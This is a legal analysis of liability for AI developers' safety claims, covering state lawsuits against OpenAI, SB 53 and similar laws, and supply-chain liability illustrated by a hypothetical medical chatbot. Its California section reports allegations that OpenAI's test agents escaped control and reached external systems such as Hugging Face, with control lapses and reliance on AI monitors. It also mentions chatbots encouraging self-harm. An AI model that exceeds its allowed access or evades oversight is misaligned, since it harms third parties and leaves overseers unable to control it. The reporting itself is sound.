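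Under the directive, a trader also misleads consumers if it advertises that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in the code, provided that the commitment is "firm" and verifiable rather than aspirational, and that consumers would probably have chosen differently. This is close to the distinction in contract law between a puff and a promise. The rule fits a code that several developers have signed better than one developer's own safety framework, because the directive is aimed at rules for traders who undertake to be bound by them.

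The United Kingdom has kept similar rules since leaving the EU. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first.

### Florida and the protections for teenagers

On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI's companies and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, in a state court in Highlands County. Four of the complaint's ten counts rely on the trade practices Act. The others include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance, which is conduct that harms the health or safety of the community. Florida is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, damages, and a court order against further misrepresentation.

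In its complaint, Florida cites Claim A, that safety is "core to our mission", as one of several ways OpenAI allegedly assured the public that ChatGPT is safe to use. Florida alleges that consumers also saw advertisements about teenagers, health and family businesses, and that the assurances and advertisements together gave a false impression of safety.

The state has more grounds for challenging Claim F, that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. It begins by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls, and the complaint's first numbered paragraph is "Not so." Florida alleges that the free version of ChatGPT does not check users' ages, and that parents receive alerts only in "limited situations" and only if the family has linked its accounts.

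OpenAI's wording was that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". The words "by default" may be the hardest to defend. Many parents would expect a default protection to work without being switched on, but Florida describes controls that depend on a voluntary step. OpenAI can reply that the phrase refers to filters that apply automatically to teenagers' accounts. A court would need to know how those filters worked for a teenager who had not linked an account or had given a false age.

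Florida also needs evidence about the right version of the product. It relies on an August 2025 study in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and obtained detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets and self-injury. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the study was published. The deaths cited in the complaint also involve older models. This evidence supports the claim that OpenAI released a dangerous product, but it is less useful for showing that a statement still online in June 2026 was false then.

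OpenAI's public response mostly concerned two shootings described in the complaint. According to the radio station WIXY, the company said its models had repeatedly encouraged the alleged gunmen to seek real-world support. That responds to the allegation that ChatGPT helped cause the deaths but does not address what OpenAI told parents.

### The eight states

Other states were already investigating OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that a group of them had asked the company for information on a wide range of topics and that it was cooperating. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts.

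Eight U.S. states allege that OpenAI broke their consumer-protection laws by misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and not disclosing known risks (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They say that the chatbot reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages users to harm themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports a narrower allegation, that OpenAI led people to believe ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit.

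The allegation about testing is probably the easier of the two to prove. "Safe" could mean many things for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but OpenAI has records of which tests it ran before each release and how long they took. Whether the testing was "adequate" is still a matter of judgement, but the states could compare it with OpenAI's own published policy, so the court would not have to invent a standard.

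Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Xinhua reports that some of the states also want to restrict OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show they are aligned with human values. These requests go well beyond the usual remedy for a misleading claim, which is an order to stop making it or correct it. A court that found only deception would have little reason to stop OpenAI from training models, so the states would probably need to win on unfairness or nuisance to get that order.

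*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rival products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". The remark about perfection is a fair reply to anyone who reads "safe" as a promise that nothing will go wrong. But calling the protections "industry-leading" is itself a safety claim. In *L.A. Taxi*, the judge thought consumers could take Uber's similar phrase "best in class" as factual when they read it with Uber's other claims.

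In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections on subjects such as suicide. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the states' complaints may have happened before then. The states reply that the new version is not clearly safer, and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews products for children, found that some of its protections did not work as intended. Improving a product does not excuse an earlier false statement, but it could reduce the need for a court order governing future conduct.

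### California and the Hugging Face incident

The third group of allegations is about how OpenAI tests models before release. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached external systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened his own investigation and sued two OpenAI companies on 16 November.

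The case centres on Claim D, that OpenAI tests its experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. The California Attorney General also challenges OpenAI's assurances that it monitors its models robustly and tests them in secure environments. He says these statements mislead customers and the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the July incident that its agents were using other people's systems, and learned of the incident only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

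If California can prove this, it has good evidence against the claim of "constant oversight", because people watching constantly would normally notice before the victim told them. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is harder to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control. If these were minor lapses that staff caught within minutes, they might even support OpenAI's claim to be watching.

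"Oversight" may also mean something different to the public and to a developer. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests. A developer could honestly call that constant oversight, but a reader who took the phrase to mean monitoring by people would be misled. Under a consumer-protection statute, the reader's understanding prevails if it is reasonable.

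California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. The state seeks an injunction, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). In a separate complaint against Hyundai, the California Attorney General describes such penalties as mandatory for each act of unfair competition.

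OpenAI may argue that remarks about laboratory testing are not advertising, but California's Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had issued press releases and letters defending the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held by four to three that these statements were commercial speech, which the state's false advertising laws could cover. They concerned Nike's own operations, and Nike had made them partly to keep customers. OpenAI's statements about its testing look much the same, especially those addressed to businesses that run its agents on their own networks.

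OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and would continue to work with Bonta's office. OpenAI may be helped by the problem being industry-wide if it argues that it was not unusually careless, but this does not help show that the testing was under strict control. It could also hurt OpenAI, because a company that knows a problem is common has less excuse for assuring people that it has it under control.

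Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. In the complaint, as quoted by Johnson, the state describes OpenAI's response to its subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information". Subpoena power is one of a state's main practical advantages over a customer, who usually has to sue and survive a motion to dismiss before demanding a developer's test logs.

The suit was less than three weeks old in early December. None of the ten state cases appears to have produced a published ruling on puffery, and OpenAI has not used the word in its public statements. Puffery is still an obvious defence for claim A, but it would be a poor one for claim D, which describes what OpenAI does.

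The size of any penalty would depend largely on how the court counts violations. In a case against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California trial judge counted some 275,000 marketing communications and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, or about $344 million in total. An appeal court upheld about $302 million of that in 2022. If a court found that a misleading statement from OpenAI had reached 100,000 Californians and counted each person reached as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million per defendant. If it counted one web page as one violation, the maximum would be $2,500.

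### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the best guide to how such a case might go. The state sued in December 2023, alleging that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for young people despite contrary findings in its own research and warnings from its staff. Meta replied that it had disclosed the risks, worked hard to remove harmful material, and never claimed to catch all of it.

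The judge let the case go to trial, and in March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had taken unconscionable advantage of children's inexperience. It set the penalties at $375 million. The state's Unfair Practices Act allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations.

Meta's defense was much like OpenAI's remark that no system can be perfect, and it did not persuade the jury. That should encourage the states suing over claim F. But juries don't give reasons, so the verdict does not show which of Meta's statements were specific enough to be false, and it does not bind courts elsewhere. New Mexico could also compare Meta's public statements with years of internal research. The states suing OpenAI will need equally strong documents, which may be why California emphasizes the subpoenas so heavily.

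Fortune reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to settle claims by nearly every state for $18 billion and promised stronger protections for children. Most of the cases against OpenAI could end the same way, with large payments and new safety features but no ruling on what a developer may say about safety.

### SB 53 and the duty not to mislead about catastrophe

Consumer-protection statutes apply to every business, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to specifically address what frontier developers say about danger. The law defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models", or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million,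 must also not mislead anyone about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework" (the law's term for a safety framework).

The prohibition does not apply to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A large developer that violates the prohibition faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty.

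The exception is much like the reasonable-grounds defence in the Misrepresentation Act 1967. But under Florida's statute, an honest and careful statement can still be deceptive if it is likely to mislead people, although the company would avoid the penalty for willful violations.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control.

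SB 53 therefore covers claim C, that the risk from misaligned models is low, if the model is large enough. Anthropic would rely on the exception, and METR's qualified agreement with its rating would help. The law does not cover claim F, because a chatbot that harms teenagers one at a time does not cause a catastrophe as California defines it. It also does not cover claim A, unless OpenAI made that claim in a passage about catastrophic risk.

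SB 53 might cover Claim D, since control over experimental agents is part of managing the risk that they escape. Yet the heading of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. One possible reason is that the Unfair Competition Law has no good-faith exception. Another is that its penalties, though only $2,500 each, can multiply with the size of the audience, whereas a court might treat one statement as a single violation under SB 53.

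### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish a framework and a report on each new model, and to send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months. Pao and colleagues point out that the Act expressly prohibits materially false or misleading statements in what developers send to the state. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

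Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state does. If an auditor found that a company had not followed its own procedures, a regulator would have evidence that a customer or journalist would struggle to get alone.

The EU AI Act concentrates on what developers tell the authorities. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model for intentionally or negligently giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Misleading advertising, which could include a launch announcement, falls under the directive on unfair commercial practices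 instead.

| Law | Statements it covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's trade practices Act | Any business's statements to consumers | $10,000 per willful violation |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Any business's statements to the public | $2,500 per violation |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers' statements about catastrophic risk or their frameworks | $1 million per violation |
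| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers' submissions to the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Model providers' replies to the Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The incident reports may matter more than the penalties, because they can be used as evidence that a developer's public statements were false. After its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Pao and colleagues explain that Cruise had to report the accident to federal and state regulators, and that the court later compared those reports with its public statements. The discrepancies were enough to support allegations that the statements were false and that Cruise knew it. An AI developer that reports a loss of control to New York within three days, then describes its testing as secure in a blog post the following week, will create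 the same kind of evidence.

A recent Connecticut law could help to prove knowledge. It requires large frontier developers to give their directors and officers quarterly summaries of anonymous internal reports about catastrophic risk. A director who has received such a summary cannot easily claim not to have known about the staff's concerns.

### When a developer breaks its own framework

Claim E, the promise to pause development unless adequate safeguards are in place, is very hard for a customer to enforce. SB 53 makes enforcement easier for the state. A large frontier developer must write a framework, choosing most of the wording itself, then publish it and comply with it. Failing to comply is itself a violation, with the same maximum penalty of $1 million. California does not have to show that anyone read the promise, paid for it or lost money when the developer broke it.

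The duty to comply with their own frameworks gives developers a reason to write them cautiously. A framework that says "we will pause" creates an obligation, but one that says "we will consider a range of responses, including a pause" creates very little. Developers may also revise their frameworks, as long as they publish any material change within 30 days and give their reasons. Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If the duty covers only the compliance framework, breaking the more ambitious policy would not by itself violate it. Anthropic would still be liable for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk in either document.

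The first public accusation under this part of the law came within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. The dispute resembles an ordinary argument about what a contract means, but the Midas Project could not take it to court because only the attorney general can sue.

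Nine months later the attorney general made a related accusation under the older statute. According to Headwaters Wire, California alleges that OpenAI did not set up the continuous, robust monitoring called for in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Under unfair competition law, the state can argue that the framework misled the public about what OpenAI was doing, or that testing dangerous models without the promised monitoring was itself unfair. OpenAI's answer will presumably depend on the framework's exact wording, including whether it described monitoring already in place or only planned.

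### Does federal law displace any of this?

Congress has not passed a law that replaces the states' rules on AI safety claims. A comprehensive AI bill was still pending in November 2026, even though, as Barmann notes, OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 and laws like it remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

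General consumer-protection law is less vulnerable to federal preemption, since the FTC Act has coexisted with state statutes on the same subject for decades. Florida cites the federal rules on children's online privacy as evidence of public policy but expressly disclaims any federal claim, probably so that OpenAI cannot move the case to federal court.

Internet companies often rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects them from liability for what other people post. Meta raised this defense in New Mexico, but the judge refused to dismiss the case. The defense looks even weaker for an AI developer's safety claims, because the developer wrote them itself.

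The newer laws are more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge because they require companies to speak as well as to speak truthfully. xAI has asked a federal court to block a different California law, which makes developers publish information about their training data. In March 2026 the judge refused to suspend that law while the case continues, reasoning that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality, according to Pao and colleagues. xAI has appealed. If it wins, developers could use the ruling to challenge the duty to publish a safety framework. A ban on misleading advertising would probably survive, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

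## Who bears the liability along the supply chain

Civil penalties mostly go to the state that sued, so a person harmed by a model usually still has to find a company that will pay. Several companies may stand between that person and the developer, and each may have repeated the developer's safety claim, altered it or never mentioned it.

Suppose a developer reports in its model card that its model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of medical questions in a test. The true figure was 2%, but a tester had carelessly left out most of the failures. A cloud company resells access to the model. A small software company, the deployer, buys that access, builds a chatbot for clinics and advertises it with the 0.2% figure. A private clinic in Leeds buys the chatbot. One of the clinic's patients asks the chatbot about her tablets, takes a dangerous dose on its advice and spends three weeks in hospital. English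 law governs every contract.

### Four contracts between the developer and the patient

The patient has a contract with the clinic, which must provide its services with reasonable care and skill. She would have to show that the clinic used the chatbot carelessly, for example by letting it answer questions about doses without a pharmacist checking the answers. If the clinic had told her that the chatbot was safe and she used it for that reason, section 50 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 could make that statement a term of the contract, and she would not have to prove carelessness.

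The clinic can sue the software company, which used the 0.2% figure to sell its own product. If the figure was only a representation, the software company will try to show that it had reasonable grounds for believing it, and a card from a well-known developer may be enough. But the developer tested the model without the instructions and database of medicines that the software company later added, and these could have changed how often the chatbot gave harmful answers. If the software company presented 0.2% as the chatbot's rate without testing the chatbot, it would have had poor grounds for the claim even if the card had been right about the model.

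The clinic would do even better if the figure was a term, because it would then not matter how careful the software company had been. The software company could not very convincingly compare itself to the private seller in *Oscar Chess*, who had copied a date from a registration book, because the company sells medical chatbots for a living and could have tested this one.

The chain of contract claims is most likely to break at the cloud company. It probably said nothing about harmful answers beyond linking to the card, and a company does not normally promise that the developer's figures are right just by linking to them. However, some cloud companies also require their customers to accept the developer's terms. The software company then has a contract with the developer and can sue it under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, subject to the developer's liability cap.

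The clinic has no such contract. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 sometimes allows a third party to enforce a contract intended to benefit it, but businesses routinely exclude the Act in their standard terms. To claim against the developer, the clinic needs either a collateral contract, as in *Shanklin Pier*, or a non-contractual claim.

### Suing the developer for carelessness

Since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), English law has allowed people to claim for careless statements even when they have no contract with whoever made them. An advertising agency asked a bank whether one of the agency's clients was creditworthy, received a favourable answer and lost about £17,000 when the client failed. The House of Lords accepted that a person with special knowledge who takes responsibility for a statement can be liable to someone who relies on it. The agency still lost because the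 bank had given its answer "without responsibility".

The House of Lords limited such claims in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, whose accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, and then took the company over. It sued the auditors, alleging that Fidelity had actually made a loss. The Court of Appeal thought that the auditors owed Caparo a duty of care as an existing shareholder, but the Lords held that they owed it none. For purely financial loss, the Lords confined liability to statements made to a known recipient for a specific, known purpose. Fidelity's auditors had reported to help shareholders supervise the management, but Caparo had used the accounts for a different purpose, to decide whether to buy.

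A model card is much like Fidelity's accounts, since anyone can read it and the developer may have written it for researchers and regulators. The resemblance will grow as laws such as New York's RAISE Act make safety documents compulsory, because a developer can then argue that it publishes them for public oversight and not to guide purchases. The clinic would have a somewhat better claim if it had relied on a launch announcement, which the developer writes for buyers. It would have a good claim if the developer's staff had sent it the model card in answer to a question about patient safety.

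The patient is in a stronger position than the clinic because she was physically injured, and the limits in *Caparo* concern financial loss. Since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a manufacturer has owed a duty of care to people it should expect its product to reach. A court would probably apply the same principle to a developer that knows others will build medical tools on its model, though English courts have not settled the point. The patient would use the false figure as evidence that the developer tested the model badly.

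She would also have to show that the carelessness caused her injury. She could do this by showing that the clinic would not have bought the chatbot if the card had given the true rate. The developer might reply that the clinic had accepted some risk, since even the published rate of 0.2% means one harmful answer in every 500. But the true rate is one in every 50. If patients' questions resemble those in the test, nine out of ten harmful answers are beyond the number implied by the published rate.

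An outsider who cannot see the developer's tests will find it difficult to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposes that when a model "clearly contravenes legitimate expectations of safe performance", American courts should let a jury decide a negligence case without further proof of carelessness. A published error rate would help show what people could legitimately expect. Ramakrishnan also wants developers to owe a duty of care for financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. That duty might help a clinic if its chatbot stole from it, but probably not if the chatbot gave bad advice.

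The clinic has one indirect way to recover money from the developer. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a defendant can claim a fair share of what it pays from anyone else who is liable for the same damage. If the developer and the clinic are both liable to the patient, the clinic can recover part of the compensation it pays her from the developer without a contract and without satisfying *Caparo*, but it cannot recover its own lost business this way.

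### Is a model a product?

If the clinic were in the United States, the patient might not have to prove carelessness. In *Baxter v. Ford* (1932), a man bought a Ford from a dealer after reading in Ford's catalogues that it had a shatterproof windscreen. A pebble broke the windscreen, and he lost an eye. The Supreme Court of Washington held that he could sue Ford although he had no contract with it, because an ordinary buyer could not have discovered by inspection that the claim was untrue. The dealer, whose contract with the buyer excluded warranties, was not liable.

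Section 402B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, made this a general rule in 1965. A business that sells goods and misrepresents an important fact about them to the public is liable for physical harm to a consumer who justifiably relied on the statement. It is liable even if it was not fraudulent or careless and never dealt with the consumer. The California court applied this rule to the Golfing Gizmo, which the injured boy's mother had given him.

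Section 402B looks well suited to a false figure in a model card. The patient need not have read the card herself, because under the official commentary it can be enough that a buyer relied on it and passed the goods on to the person they injured. A court might treat the clinic as that buyer. But section 402B covers only physical harm, so it would not compensate the clinic for its financial losses. It also covers only goods, so the patient would have to persuade the court that a hosted model counts as goods.

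Strict product liability is hard to apply to chatbots partly because they produce words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after eating mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product for strict liability purposes, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be one.

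*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent test of how this applies to chatbots. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented personalities. The company argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss the product claims. She held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

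That distinction is awkward for the patient, wherever she lives, because a wrong dose is an idea the chatbot expressed. She would have to argue that the defect is in the design, such as the lack of a check on doses. A claim that the app gives harmful answers ten times as often as the developer reported also seems to be about how the app works rather than any one answer.

The court ruled in *Garcia* before hearing any evidence, and its ruling does not bind other courts. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that such early victories will give claimants "false hope". Google and Character.AI settled Garcia's case and those of other families in January 2026. They admitted no liability in the court filings, Fortune (2026) reported, and the court dismissed Garcia's suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle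 lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appeal court therefore decided whether the app was a product. Florida argues in its suit against OpenAI that ChatGPT is a product, so a Florida court may have to rule on the question.

The European Union has settled most of this by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including software that customers only use over the internet. A product already on sale counts as new if an update substantially modifies it. A patient in Lyon could sue the software company as the maker of the chatbot, and the developer as the maker of a defective component, without proving that either was careless. Neither company could exclude this liability by contract.

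A product is defective under the directive if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and a court must consider how the maker presented it. A developer that publishes a harmful-answer rate of 0.2% may therefore raise the standard its model must meet. A warning that answers may be wrong does not lower that standard to the same extent, because under the directive's preamble, warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. The patient need not show that she read or relied on any statement.

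The directive compensates only individuals, for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property and data, so the clinic would get nothing for its business losses. The preamble excludes information as such, which leaves room for an argument like the one in *Garcia*. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product although its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's maker will cite that case, and the patient will reply that a chatbot, unlike a newspaper column, generates a new answer for each reader.

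### When the deployer answers for the developer's words

A deployer that repeats a developer's safety claim as its own is liable for it as if the claim had originated with the deployer. In contract cases, it can reduce the risk by attributing the figure to the developer. The statement "The developer reports a rate of 0.2% in its own test" is true as long as the developer did report that rate. It would still mislead a customer if the deployer had seen much worse results in its own trials and did not disclose them.

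Attributing a safety claim to the model's developer protects the software company less when it sells to consumers. If the company sold a health app to consumers in the UK, section 34 of the Consumer Rights Act would require the app to be of satisfactory quality, which includes safety. A court would judge this partly by public statements about the app's specific characteristics, including statements by its "producer". The developer of the underlying model may not count as the app's producer, so it is uncertain whether a model card would be relevant.

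The EU's 2019 directive on digital services, Directive 2019/770, is wider. Its Article 8 counts public statements by anyone in "previous links of the chain of transactions", which plainly includes a developer. So a trader in the EU could be in breach because its app falls short of a figure the trader never published. The directive does not apply to healthcare, so patients could not use it against a clinic, but subscribers to a general health app could use it against the app's trader.

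Under the EU rule, the trader has a defence if it can show that it did not know of the statement and could not reasonably have known, that someone had publicly corrected the statement before the sale, or that the statement could not have influenced the consumer. Section 34 has close equivalents. A company that built its product on the model would struggle to prove that it did not know about the card. Its best protection is therefore a prompt public correction by the developer, but it does not control whether or when the developer issues one.

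Under Article 20 of the same directive, a trader that has to compensate a consumer because of someone earlier in the chain must have a right of redress against that person. National law decides how this right works, and the developer's liability cap may still restrict it. Small deployers are probably the most exposed companies in the chain, because consumer law prevents them from passing the loss on to consumers and the developer's terms limit how much they can recover from the developer.

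### Officers, evaluators and investors

A company's directors are not normally parties to its contracts, so a customer who proves that a safety claim was a term can recover only from the company. Claims under section 2(1) of the 1967 Act are also limited to the company.

Officers can still be liable for what they do personally. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), a couple opened a health-food shop on the strength of a company's over-optimistic forecasts. The shop failed and the company was wound up, so the couple sued the company's managing director. The House of Lords rejected the claim because he had not personally taken responsibility for the forecasts, although the company had used his experience as a selling point. Liability for fraud does not depend on taking responsibility in this way. In *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002), the Lords held a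 managing director personally liable for documents that he knew were false.

The Florida Attorney General is trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Nine of the ten counts in the state's complaint name him as well as the companies. The state alleges that he personally chose which ChatGPT features to release and pushed out GPT-4o without sufficient safety review. American courts generally hold individuals responsible for a company's deceptive practice if they took part in it, or if they knew about it and could control it, so the case against Altman will depend on evidence of his role.

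Only the fraudulent misrepresentation count leaves Altman out. Florida does not explain why, but that count relies on OpenAI's statements about teenagers, and fraud usually requires proof of what a particular speaker knew. In *Garcia*, by contrast, the judge let claims proceed against Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* recorded this at the time. She also let claims proceed against Google because of its involvement in the technology, according to Mealey's. That part of the ruling could worry cloud companies that help build the models they resell.

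Under *Caparo*, an outside evaluator that wrongly endorses a safety claim is protected from liability unless it knows who will rely on its work and why. In *Galoo Ltd v Bright Grahame Murray* (1994), the Court of Appeal struck out most of a claim against a company's auditors but let one part go forward because the auditors knew that a particular buyer would use the accounts to calculate the price. METR published its review of Anthropic's risk report for everyone, so a clinic would have almost no chance of suing METR successfully over it. An evaluator that wrote a report for one hospital's purchase would be much more exposed to liability.

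Evaluators may also owe a duty of care when people are physically hurt. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly, and a passenger was injured when it crashed. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care. But the aircraft could not legally have flown without his certificate, whereas a developer can generally release a model without an evaluator's approval. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 will be closer to the inspector's position, though their main task is to check whether developers follow their own procedures.

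Investors have some of the strongest rights of anyone outside the customer's contract. American shareholders who sue for fraud over publicly traded shares can usually ask the court to presume that they relied on a false statement, because the market price reflected it, but they still have to prove fraud. Buyers in a share offering can bring the no-fault claim at issue in *Omnicare*, generally without proving reliance. Directors and the banks that manage the offering may also be liable unless they investigated properly. Claim C, that the risk from misaligned models is low, would carry much more legal risk for Anthropic in its share-offering documents than it does in a risk report. The company would pay any damages, so other shareholders would bear much of the cost.

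### Indemnities and insolvency

Legal liability decides who has to pay first, but an indemnity can move the loss to someone else. If the patient in Leeds wins £300,000 from the clinic, and the software company has agreed to indemnify the clinic in full, the clinic ends up paying nothing. If the software company's contract with the developer caps the developer's liability at 12 months' fees, here £60,000, and the cap is enforceable, the company can recover £60,000 from the developer, whose tester made the mistake, and bears the other £240,000 itself.

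The software company could be worse off if the patient sued the developer directly. Under an indemnity like the one OpenAI asks of business customers, the developer could pay the £300,000 and then demand it from the software company. The software company would argue that the developer's false figure had induced it to sign, and English courts want clear wording before they make one business pay for another's carelessness. But it would still have to defend a claim for the full amount over a test it had no part in.

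An indemnity protects the clinic only to the extent that the company that gave it can pay. If the software company became insolvent and could pay its creditors 10p in the pound, the clinic would recover £30,000 and lose £270,000. The £60,000 from the developer would be shared among all the software company's creditors. The clinic might still be able to claim directly against the software company's insurer under the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010, if the policy covered this kind of loss.

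The clearest example so far is Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports. The costs look like the bigger problem, since by August it was losing $8–9 million a month. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that their investigations had found possible violations, including misrepresentations about product safety. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), only Kentucky had sued, and its suit also named the founders.

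Character.ai is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the buyer's contract, signed in November, requires a court order that the buyer is not liable for "any user interactions" before the sale. If the judge agrees, a family whose child was harmed in 2025 will be unable to sue the app's new owner and would have to claim against what is left of the old company.

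There may not be much money left for ordinary claimants against Character.AI. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer had raised its bid to more than $32 million, and that Disney would pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets. The court was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December. Together they are worth more than $52 million, while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the debts at more than $50 million. But the debts could be far higher than that, and secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid before ordinary claimants. If the company kept losing money at August's rate, it would lose more than $20 million between filing and the planned closing on 31 December.

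Bankruptcy also halts most private lawsuits against the company. A state can usually continue a consumer-protection case, but it has to wait with the other creditors to collect any money. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2024, in a case about the drug maker Purdue Pharma, that a bankruptcy plan cannot cancel claims against people or companies that are not themselves bankrupt unless the claimants consent. A claim against a founder or a wealthy partner such as Google may therefore be worth more than a claim against the company that made the statement.

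The table compares the three contractual categories with regulated statements, meaning those that a consumer-protection statute or a law such as SB 53 covers. It assumes that every company can pay.

| Kind of statement | Who is liable | To whom | Fault required | Who is left with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puff | Nobody | Nobody | None applies | The buyer |
| Representation | The business that made it | The other party to its contract; outsiders only in limited cases, such as a known recipient with a known purpose | For damages, at least carelessness; under the 1967 Act the speaker must disprove it, but an outsider must prove it | The buyer, if the speaker had reasonable grounds; most people further down the chain |
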